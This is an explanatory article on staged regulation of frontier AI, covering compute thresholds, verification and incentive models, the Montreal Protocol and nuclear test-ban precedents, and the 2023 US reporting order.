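# Staged AI governance: from compute reporting to limits on development

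## How a staged regime works and what it needs first

Staged AI governance regulates advanced artificial intelligence by increasing developers' obligations in steps. It usually begins with a light duty, such as telling a government how much computing power a company used to train a model, and leaves audits, limits or bans for later. The steps may follow a timetable or depend on an event, such as a model failing a safety test. The European Union and California have passed laws that take the first steps, and researchers have drafted treaties that would go much further.

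The rules concern a small class of AI systems. An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer adjusts by running large amounts of data through specialised chips. This process is called training, and running the finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Governments pay attention to them because more capable models could help people build weapons or break into computer networks, and because some researchers fear that humans could lose control of such systems. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists, so most staged regimes start with the processing power, or compute, used in training, which governments can observe in advance.

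### Why governments regulate compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for regulating compute rather than the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and talent. Compute is physical, and at large scale it is hard to hide. The paper calculates that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a large one in 2024, draws more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling and networking. A facility of that size needs a big building, permits and an allocation of electricity. Officials can also count chips and look up how fast each one runs, but there is no good unit for measuring a research team's talent.

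The owner of a chip can also refuse to rent it or disconnect a customer, and a chip that one customer is using is unavailable to others. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the United States government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Finally, a handful of firms make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so a government can in principle control supply at a few points.

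Big clusters in known places have these properties. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that a state could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that training spread over many locations would be harder to find. A satellite image of a building also doesn't show what the chips inside are computing. To learn that, a government needs the owner to keep records and hand them over, which raises problems of privacy and commercial secrecy.

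### Measuring a training run

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP the chips perform. This is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, or operations per second, which is the speed of a chip or cluster. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car travels, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies.

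Take a developer with 20,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is about the speed of an H100. The chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that the developer gets 40% of the rated speed out of them, and that the run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ that the United States chose in 2023 and that California's law also uses. The run would pass the European threshold after about two weeks and would need about 145 days to reach the American one. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, assumed a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100. At that price, the chips alone would cost the developer about $78 million. Cost is part of the appeal of thresholds, since a high one exempts universities and small firms.

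A compute threshold is useful only to the extent that compute tracks danger, and the link is indirect. More training compute reduces a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk. Heim and Koessler pointed out that each of these correlations is imperfect, which makes compute a crude guide to risk. They still preferred it to the alternatives because a developer can estimate compute before training starts and an outsider can check it afterwards. Testing for dangerous capabilities measures risk more directly, but it requires a model that is at least partly trained.

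Regulators also have to decide which operations count, and no agreed standard exists. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run that gives a model its general knowledge, because later adjustments usually add around 1% to the total and other companies repeat them many times on the same model. The European rule counts everything a developer does to enhance a model before release, including generating artificial training data. The choice matters for models near the threshold and for developers that spend heavily after pre-training. Heim and Koessler themselves cited estimates that later enhancements can improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

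A fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time, because developers keep finding algorithms that reach the same capability with fewer operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that, for language models, these improvements have been equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months. If that rate held for three years, a capability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 6 × 10²³, far below the European threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation as another way to stay under a threshold. A developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets comparable capability with much less compute.

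Training-compute thresholds also miss gains made at inference. A model can often do better if it reasons at length or if its operator samples many answers and picks the best, and neither adds to training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates this with a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in a system that uses more compute at inference. None of the threshold regimes it compares imposes a duty on inference.

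These are all reasons to lower thresholds over time, but there are also reasons to raise them. Models of a given size may prove harmless, and as chips get cheaper, small organisations will gradually cross the threshold. Somebody therefore needs the legal power to raise or lower it.

### The stages

Proposals differ in detail, but their obligations fall into five broad stages:

1. Reporting: a developer tells a government or the public what it is training, with how much compute, and what precautions it takes.
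2. Audit: outsiders check those statements, test the model, and inspect the developer's security and management.
3. Duties that depend on findings: a developer whose model shows a dangerous capability must add safeguards, delay its release or pause its training.
4. Cap: nobody may train above a set amount of compute without special permission, whatever the tests show.
5. Prohibition: governments forbid a class of models or research, sometimes with an exception for a joint international laboratory.

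The order reflects Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude metric should trigger only light, reversible requirements, and that more burdensome requirements need better evidence. A regulator has to decide which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, the threshold at which rules apply, and what the rules require. On this view, compute alone can justify asking a company for a report or an evaluation, and the evaluation results should then determine which safeguards the company must adopt. A cap on training compute breaks with the principle because it attaches a very burdensome restriction to a crude metric. Supporters of caps accept the imprecision because they doubt that anyone can yet test for the dangers that concern them.

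Some regimes apply several levels at once to models of different sizes, rather than one after another. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several such designs. In one draft treaty, by Tolga Bilge, only a joint international laboratory may develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody may go above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The 90-day run in the example would be illegal from the day this treaty took effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead introduces its measures in stages. The United States and China first track chips and make limited declarations, then notify each other of large training runs in advance, and only afterwards negotiate verified limits.

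### Triggers, decisions and exits

A staged regime needs a trigger, meaning an event, date or measurement that moves it from one stage to the next. The loosest arrangement is the framework convention, a treaty that states general aims and leaves specific obligations to later agreements called protocols. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, favour this form for AI because governments can sign it before they agree on details. Because such a treaty could stay vague indefinitely, they recommend listing the intended protocols at the outset, with dates for negotiating them. Scholefield and colleagues propose a tighter treaty, under which public AI safety institutes would audit any model above a compute threshold during training. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the developer's government would have to ensure that development paused.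 Such a finding would move that developer to a stricter stage without new negotiations.

Choosing a trigger partly means choosing who sets it. The European Commission can amend the European threshold itself. Some treaty drafts leave changes to a yearly meeting of member states, which is slower than the review every couple of months that Heim and Koessler suggest. An expert body can act faster, but governments may hesitate to hand a decision with large economic consequences to people who weigh the risks differently.

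Designers have thought much less about how restrictions end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, ozone and climate. None includes a test for when its purpose has been achieved and the whole agreement may lapse. They mainly cover what happens if a party wants to leave early. For a cap on training compute, Finke distinguished a relaxation condition, which raises the limit, from a termination condition, which abolishes it.

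Each candidate test for relaxing the cap has a weakness. A fixed expiry date is simple to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether the danger has passed, and developers who expect the cap to lapse can spend the last months preparing for a rush. Requiring some years without a serious AI accident invites sabotage by anyone who wants the cap to stay. Progress in safety research is the most accurate test, but there is little precedent for it and no agreement on how to judge it. Finke's recommendation combines several of these. The cap would last five years while a new organisation drafted the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties then failed to agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. A party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which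 took about four months, because a country outside the treaty might catch up in that time.

### What has to be in place first

Six preconditions for a successful stage recur across the proposals: a shared view of the danger, something measurable, legal authority, verification, few enough actors, and compliance that is less burdensome than refusal.

The parties need a shared view of the danger because they have to agree on what they are preventing. Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument by Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis that common scientific understanding came before progress on climate change and biodiversity. Governments disagree deeply about the dangers of AI. They may fear misuse by terrorists, loss of control, military surprise or mass unemployment, and a measure that helps against one of these may do nothing about another.

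Compute is an adequate measure for the reporting stage and for a cap. In the middle stages, duties depend on tests of what a model can do, which are a much weaker measure. Small changes in the wording of a question can shift a model's score considerably. A model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably of little use to someone building a weapon, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. The British government's AI safety institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

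Legal authority means an official can lawfully demand information, enter premises or stop a training run. That authority also has to last. An American president created the first reporting duty tied to compute by executive order, and his successor revoked it.

Verification lets one party check that another's declarations are true. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that reaching an agreement at all may depend on verification, because a state that cannot trust its rivals to hold back will see its own restraint as a strategic handicap and refuse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives inspectors three tasks: finding where the compute is, confirming that known compute is not carrying out a large training run, and establishing that the results of model evaluations are authentic. Customs records, electricity use and site visits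 can help them find compute. Several proposed checks on what the chips are doing depend on hardware features that still need research and that manufacturers might have to add to chips already in service.

The number of actors affects everything else, since each additional developer or state has to be monitored and can refuse. The cost condition becomes harder to meet at later stages. A modest fine is enough to make reporting worthwhile for a frontier developer because filing a report costs very little, but a cap may prevent the developer from building the product it hoped to build. In another proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review, Robert Trager and colleagues would tie trade to compliance by having certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This works only if the participating states' markets are too valuable for other states to lose.

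A national reporting rule can start with a measurable quantity, legal authority and some way to check what companies file. An international cap needs all six preconditions in several countries at once.

### When a report changes behaviour

A game with two developers, A and B, shows when a report alone can slow development. Each developer chooses to hold back or race without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

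| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers prefer mutual restraint, but each fears holding back alone, which has a payoff of zero. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. A's expected payoff is 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is therefore the better choice for A when *p* is above two-thirds.

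Suppose A initially thinks B is equally likely to race or hold back. A's average payoff is then 2.5 for racing and 2 for holding back, so A races, even though it would prefer that both hold back. If B's reports convince A that B is 80% likely to hold back, the averages become 2.8 for racing and 3.2 for holding back, so A holds back without any legal ban or fine.

The reports have to be credible, however. A developer that intends to race earns 3 if its rival holds back and only 2 if the rival races too, so it gains by falsely announcing restraint. Unchecked reports would therefore be worth little. Even credible reports do not guarantee the better outcome, because if each developer is convinced that the other will race, racing is still its best response.

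Suppose racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner expects to dominate the market or the military balance. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p* on average, and holding back is worth 4*p*. Racing is better by 2 − *p*, which is at least 1 whatever A believes about B, so even a perfectly honest report from B would not change A's choice. Only a penalty for racing or a payment for holding back can make holding back the better choice. If the rival is certain to hold back, a penalty of just over 1 is enough when inspectors always catch the offender, and just over 2 when they catch half of offenders. Reports can still serve as evidence for imposing the penalty.

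The penalty for cheating may simply be that the rival starts racing again. If B discovers A's cheating in time and resumes racing, A ends up with 2 instead of 5, so a chance of discovery above one-third is enough to make cheating worse for A than complying. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) worked out a fuller version of this game for two countries that pause development together. The payoffs are 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for an unanswered breakout, 1.0 for a mutual race and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. With these payoffs, a 32% chance of timely detection removes the incentive to cheat. Monitoring at that level only deters cheating, and a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time.

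Gan added two complications that matter for staged regimes. Monitoring costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains from cooperating. The required monitoring also grows as the pause goes on, because the countries keep installing chips that a secret programme could use. In Gan's example, the trailing country needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats from the first day, but only 5.7 months if it starts cheating two years in. Cooperation is worth the cost of monitoring until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, but if it costs twice as much, the countries never agree to cooperate. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The example also shows that a check that is adequate when an agreement begins may be too slow later, even if neither side has cheated, and this result depends much less on the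 particular numbers.

Much of the disagreement over light first stages is about which of the two games developers and states are playing. Finke notes that at the World Economic Forum in 2026 the heads of two frontier developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, both said they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Their statements suggest the first game, in which mistrust is the obstacle, but a company in the second game would also like its rivals to slow down and would have reason to say the same. The payoffs can also change. A developer that comes to believe a race is likely to end in catastrophe will value winning it less, which could turn the second game into the first.

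### Starting small

A light first stage lets governments learn before they impose stricter rules. They do not know which thresholds are right, how to count compute consistently or which tests predict harm, and a reporting duty produces information on these questions at low cost. If the first rule turns out badly, a regulator can correct it before much depends on it. Reporting can also build trust. When two parties exchange small declarations and find them accurate, each has grounds to raise its estimate of *p*, the probability in the game that the other will keep a larger promise. Reporting also builds the institutions needed to enforce a cap, because an agency that receives reports must hire technical staff, set up secure channels and learn which companies own which clusters.

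Starting with disclosure also makes political sense, because legislators who would reject a ban may accept it. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that the public may support stronger measures only after seeing concrete harm. They therefore want incident reporting to begin early, so that the evidence is on record when it is needed.

The first objection is that a staged regime delays limits. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, it grows 16- to 25-fold in two years. If algorithms also improve at the rate given above, what a training run can achieve increases a hundredfold or more over the same period. After a two-year reporting stage, governments may therefore face models quite unlike those they first studied. Finke draws a comparison with the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which committed its parties to research before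 any limits on emissions. Ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and closer to exponential.

Critics also fear that a weak first stage will become permanent. Companies adapt to it and then have an interest in keeping it, and politicians can point to it as proof that they have acted. The threshold may stay fixed while the technology changes, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that outdated legal definitions of new technologies have in the past become useless and sometimes counterproductive. The danger is greatest when the first stage includes no trigger for the next, because moving on then requires a new political decision over the opposition of the companies that the first stage left alone.

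Finke answers both objections by reversing the usual order. Restrictions would apply from the first day, and the parties would decide later when to relax them, so any delay would leave the cap in place. However, governments would need verification, legal authority and a shared view of the danger before the first stage, instead of building them during it. If they cannot get these in time, insisting on a cap first may leave them with no regime.

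## Two earlier sequences: the ozone treaties and limits on nuclear testing

Governments have twice taken a dangerous technology through stages like these. On ozone, they made a research agreement in 1985 and agreed in 1990 to phase out the main ozone-destroying chemicals. On nuclear testing, they agreed to a partial ban in 1963 and a complete one in 1996, but the complete ban is still not in force.

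### Ozone: from research to a phase-out

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 was a framework convention. Its members agreed to cooperate on research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures" under the convention and any protocols they joined (text republished by the Czech Ministry of the Environment, 2025). It set no limit on any chemical, so a country could comply without cutting production.

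Two months later, British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. They had not settled its cause by September 1987, when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol and agreed to cuts anyway. The original text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covers five CFCs and three halons, which are chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Members only had to freeze their use of halons, but they had to hold their use of CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998.

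The Protocol defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys. A country that used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 (weight 1.0) and 500 tonnes of CFC-115 (weight 0.6) had a total of 1,300. To reach 50%, it had to get down to 650, but it could choose how much of each chemical to cut.

Each stage began on a set date, and the voting rules made it easier to tighten the limits than to stop a scheduled cut. The 50% cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the members voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Tightening the limits also took two-thirds of the members voting, but they needed to represent only half of consumption. A tighter limit bound every member after six months, including those that had voted against it. Adding a new chemical was slower because it required an amendment, which each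 country had to ratify for itself. The members were to reassess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and expert panels had to review the evidence before each reassessment.

The members used both procedures in London in June 1990. They adjusted the existing limits so that CFCs would be phased out by 2000, and they adopted an amendment that added chemicals and created a fund for poorer countries. According to the United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*, the amendment came into force only in August 1992. The members met in Copenhagen later that year and moved the CFC deadline for richer countries forward to 1996.

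The chemical industry made these steps easier. A few companies produced most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. Substitutes cost more, so companies had little reason to develop them until governments were about to limit CFCs. Once companies had invested in substitutes, a complete phase-out helped them by removing cheaper competition. The members made exceptions where no substitute existed. Wikipedia's article *Montreal Protocol* lists exceptions for asthma inhalers and for fire-suppression systems in submarines and aircraft.

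### The cost of staying out

The Protocol could not take effect until at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and they accounted for two-thirds of estimated 1986 world consumption of the controlled chemicals. Without the consumption requirement, the treaty could have taken effect among countries that used few of the chemicals, while the main users carried on. The rule also prevented any single small country from blocking the treaty. The United States ratified in April 1988. The European Community and several of its members followed on 16 December, two weeks before the Protocol took effect.

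Countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions. Within a year, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members. They also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, so that they could ban those too. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their consumption. A member that made 1,000 tonnes and sold 300 to a non-member had previously counted 700 tonnes as consumption, but now had to count all 1,000, so the exports used up part of its domestic allowance. A non-member could avoid the import bans, even without joining, by showing that it met the same limits.

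Joining late brought no advantage either, because a new member immediately took on the obligations that the original members had reached by then. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay each step by ten years. Despite the trade measures and this extra time, China and India stayed out until the London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes.

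The members did all this with very little verification. Each government reported its own figures, and the procedure for dealing with violations was not ready when the members signed. A government that suspected another country of making too many CFCs had an environmental and commercial complaint, but the other country gained no military advantage. Rivals that agree to limit weapons have more to lose if the other side cheats.

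### Nuclear tests: limits set by what instruments could detect

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a complete test ban in Geneva in 1958. The Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* attributes the failure of these talks to the Soviet Union's refusal to accept the verification procedures that the other two governments thought necessary. New data suggested that underground explosions would be harder to distinguish from earthquakes than experts had assumed. The National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that American opponents of a ban treated these findings as proof that nobody could verify it, while Soviet delegates dismissed them as an excuse. In early 1960 President Eisenhower proposed banning only the tests that the planned control system could verify, which for underground tests meant explosions above a seismic magnitude of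 4.75.

The treaty the three governments signed in 1963 was simpler. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from outside the tester's territory. It allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. The treaty needed only its three original parties to come into force, so it went ahead even though France and China refused to sign. Both later complied in practice, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

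The partial ban did not reduce testing. EBSCO, a reference publisher, notes that underground tests increased after it. Some of them released radioactive gas that drifted across borders, and documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that Washington and Moscow avoided accusing each other in public. The parties had promised to seek an end to all tests and repeated the promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, records that the question came up at every review conference of that treaty from 1975. But the complete ban did not come until 33 years after the partial one. The promise had no deadline, and the ban on atmospheric tests had removed most of the fallout that had frightened the public.

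In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Instruments abroad could already detect much smaller explosions, so the problem was now measuring an explosion's size. Seismologists commonly assume that magnitude rises by about 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield. On that assumption, an error of 0.2 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 1.85, so a legal test of 150 kilotons could look like one of 277. The error depends largely on geology, because rock varies in how much of the energy it absorbs. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* used this distortion to argue against ratification.

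The negotiators had anticipated the difficulty, so each side agreed to test only at designated sites, describe the rock there, and give the yields of some explosions so that the other could calibrate its instruments. FAS notes that neither had agreed before to give the other data about its test programme. The two sides also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. From 1976 both governments said they would observe the limit, although neither had ratified the treaty. The data exchange would start only on ratification, so neither could yet rely on it.

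Ratification took another 14 years. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to measure one explosion at each other's test site, calling this the Joint Verification Experiment. American and Soviet scientists attended both explosions, in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and in the Soviet Union on 14 September. They tested a method that measures the shock wave's speed in the rock beside the bomb, which reduces the uncertainty caused by geology between the test site and a distant seismometer. The new verification rules of June 1990 allowed this method for any test planned above 50 kilotons, and on-site inspection above 35 kilotons. The treaty came into force that December.

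The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment's success with bringing about ratification. That is plausible for ratification itself, since the American government had made better verification a condition. But both sides had already said for more than a decade that they were keeping to the limit, while each monitored the other from a distance. Soviet policy on foreign inspectors was also changing more broadly at the time, so the experiment's separate effect is hard to judge.

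### The complete ban and its list of states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996. It cannot come into force until it has been ratified by 44 listed states, which had nuclear reactors at the time and took part in the negotiations. Wikipedia's article *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* lists nine whose ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in force, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

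Better instruments would not solve this. An international organisation already operates most of the planned network of seismic and other sensors, which has detected all of North Korea's tests. When the American Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, some opponents argued that very small explosions could escape detection, but they also wanted to keep the option of testing old warheads. India and Pakistan, which had tested openly the year before, wanted the weapons and were not worried about being detected.

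Thirty-five of the 44 states that must ratify the test ban, about 80%, have done so. A two-thirds rule like the ozone treaty's, applied to the number of states, would have brought the ban into force long ago. The ban would then have bound Russia, which ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification only in 2023, but not the United States or China. Requiring every listed state to ratify prevents the ban from taking effect without them, but it also gives each of the 44 a veto, and a state that uses it loses no trade or aid under the treaty.

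The ban has still influenced behaviour. Pifer (2024), in *The logic for US ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, noted that only North Korea had tested since 1998. Several of the states that block the treaty by not ratifying it had therefore followed its main rule for a quarter of a century, though they could resume testing without breaking a treaty in force.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

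Agreements of this kind are unusual. States spend heavily on weapons, although an agreed limit could leave both sides equally safe while spending less. Letting inspectors in could ease the fear of cheating, which is the usual explanation, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the obstacle is what else the inspectors would learn. A visit to check that a base holds no banned weapons may also show the other side how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to exploit the information.

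Their model gives the minimum level of monitoring. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, a state will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

where λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race, *G* is what the cheater gains from having the new weapon instead of being caught, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the reward the cheater expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

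Suppose that *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 0.5. If a secret programme has a 5% chance of success in each period, monitoring must detect it at least 21% of the time. If the chance is 10%, the minimum rises to 50%. Suppose also that any monitoring good enough to detect more than 40% of attempts would reveal how to win a war. Inspections that detect between 21% and 40% of attempts can then limit the slower weapon, but no level of inspection works for the faster one.

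Coe and Vaynman expect agreements mainly where a state can monitor its rival without the rival's help, or where inspectors can check compliance without learning much else. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. They failed to limit aircraft, partly because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Britain opposed inspections for fear of revealing how few military supplies it had. In the 1980s, American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere in the Soviet Union at any time, then realised they could not accept the same access at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on narrower checks, including a sensor at a factory exit that showed whether a missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

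Up to 1963, the nuclear test treaties fit this argument well. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet negotiators rejected compulsory inspections as "espionage". American officials took the objection seriously in a 1963 government paper, since access to Soviet territory might help the United States choose targets for a first strike. The two sides agreed on inspections in principle but not on the number, so they banned only the tests they could detect without inspections.

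The 1974 treaty's terms fit Coe and Vaynman's model less neatly. The model treats a state as either open or closed to monitoring, but the superpowers agreed to cooperate a little by exchanging geological data and test yields without admitting inspectors. The exchange had to wait for ratification, so from 1976 to 1990 they observed the limit much as the model's closed states would, each monitoring the other without its help. A limit of 150 kilotons may have needed less monitoring than a complete ban, because a test slightly over the limit would have brought little military advantage, and the lower *G* is, the less often monitoring has to catch a cheater.

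By 1988 foreign scientists were present at the test sites. The Soviet leadership's judgement had changed since 1974. The sites' remoteness may have made the trade-off mild, since inspecting a remote site chosen in advance exposes fewer other secrets than inspecting a weapons factory, but the sites had been just as remote in 1974. On the missile treaty, Coe and Vaynman found that Soviet leaders had come to believe their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic political change a larger role and argues that the uncertainty it creates can lead rivals to take a chance on intensive verification. If the severity of the trade-off depends so much on who is in power, the theory can explain past agreements better than it can predict the next one.

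Governments have also used verification as a pretext. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and be blamed. A breakdown over verification is therefore weak evidence that better instruments would have produced an agreement.

In 1959 the Soviet Union proposed to the United Nations that countries disarm in stages, with inspections becoming more intrusive as each side had less left to hide. It pointed out that early inspections would expose a country that was still armed. But a staged regime of this kind has its weakest checks in the early stages, when the parties trust each other least. The proposal never led to an agreement.

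### How far AI resembles either case

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues for treating AI like nuclear technology. He notes that data centres are large and visible, and that the AI chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. He counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control, but only one to three companies at many steps in making AI chips. He proposes that countries should be able to import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation. This resembles the ozone treaty's trade measures but would be a stronger penalty, because most countries cannot make the chips themselves. Belfield acknowledges that the nuclear comparison would weaken if developers learned to train frontier models with far less compute or spread training across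 many sites.

A treaty on AI could also copy the ozone rule on entry into force by requiring ratification from states that together hold two-thirds of the world's advanced chips. Any state with more than a third could then keep the treaty from taking effect. In practice this would give the United States a veto, but it would avoid giving one to dozens of states that hold very few chips.

The ozone comparison is weakest on substitutes. A company that stopped making CFCs could sell another chemical that cooled a refrigerator just as well. An AI developer has no such option if the capability customers want is itself the danger, as when a model that finds flaws in software can help either to repair them or to break in. Under a cap, the developer would lose sales it could not replace, and its commercial interest would not shift in favour of stricter limits as DuPont's did. AI also develops faster,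 which is Finke's reason for not waiting through a research stage as governments did in Vienna.

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, expect economic rivalry and slow ratification to rule out a major AI treaty in the near future. They would build on voluntary standards and existing institutions, which might help prepare for treaties later. The 33 years between the partial and comprehensive test bans support their pessimism about ratification, although the Montreal Protocol entered into force only 15 months after it was adopted.

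AI differs most from nuclear testing in verification. Seismometers in other countries can detect an underground explosion, but nothing detectable from a distance distinguishes a training run from ordinary commercial work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that limits are hardest to agree on when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is also widespread in the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then have to look closely at many sites to tell the uses apart, and they see many unrelated secrets because the technology is so widespread. Advanced AI has both features. A data centre may hold a company's trained models, its customers' data and military work on the same kind of chips. The closest precedent for a solution is probably the sensor at the missile factory, and researchers are trying to design checks for AI chips that would similarly confirm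 one fact without revealing other information.

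## The United States: a federal reporting rule and what replaced it

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make companies report on their largest training runs. This was the first legal duty tied to training compute, and it relied on information from the companies themselves rather than the intrusive checks that an agreement between rivals would need. The duty had been in force for just under a year when Biden's successor, Donald Trump, revoked the order. In June 2026 Trump set up a voluntary arrangement that lets officials test companies' models directly, and members of Congress have since proposed making such tests compulsory.

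### What companies had to report

Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The order also set thresholds to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The text in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, lists three:

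- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10²³ operations;
- any cluster in a single data centre that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI, with connections between its machines faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, they would pass 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. The 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier example is below the cluster threshold, but a long enough run on it would still pass the model threshold. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the model threshold. A hundred H100s would reach it in the same 29 days at a rental cost of about $125,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford. The order presumably treated biological models separately because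 a model that works only with DNA or proteins needs much less compute to become useful in its field.

Developers had to report the training they were doing or planning, who owned and held the model's parameters, and how they protected the training and the parameters from theft and sabotage. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had done on four dangers: helping people outside governments obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

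*AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) quoted Ben Buchanan, then the White House adviser on AI, as wanting to know that systems were safe before release and saying that "companies need to meet that bar". But the companies had no common standard for the tests yet, and the reporting duty gave officials no power to hold back a model that did badly.

### From a survey to a proposed rule

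On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The law that authorised the survey bars officials from publishing the answers unless the President decides that secrecy would harm national defence, so the public does not know what the companies filed.

In a September 2024 proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all or virtually all models then in use had needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The early filings therefore probably dealt mostly with plans, security and clusters, and little with finished models above the threshold.

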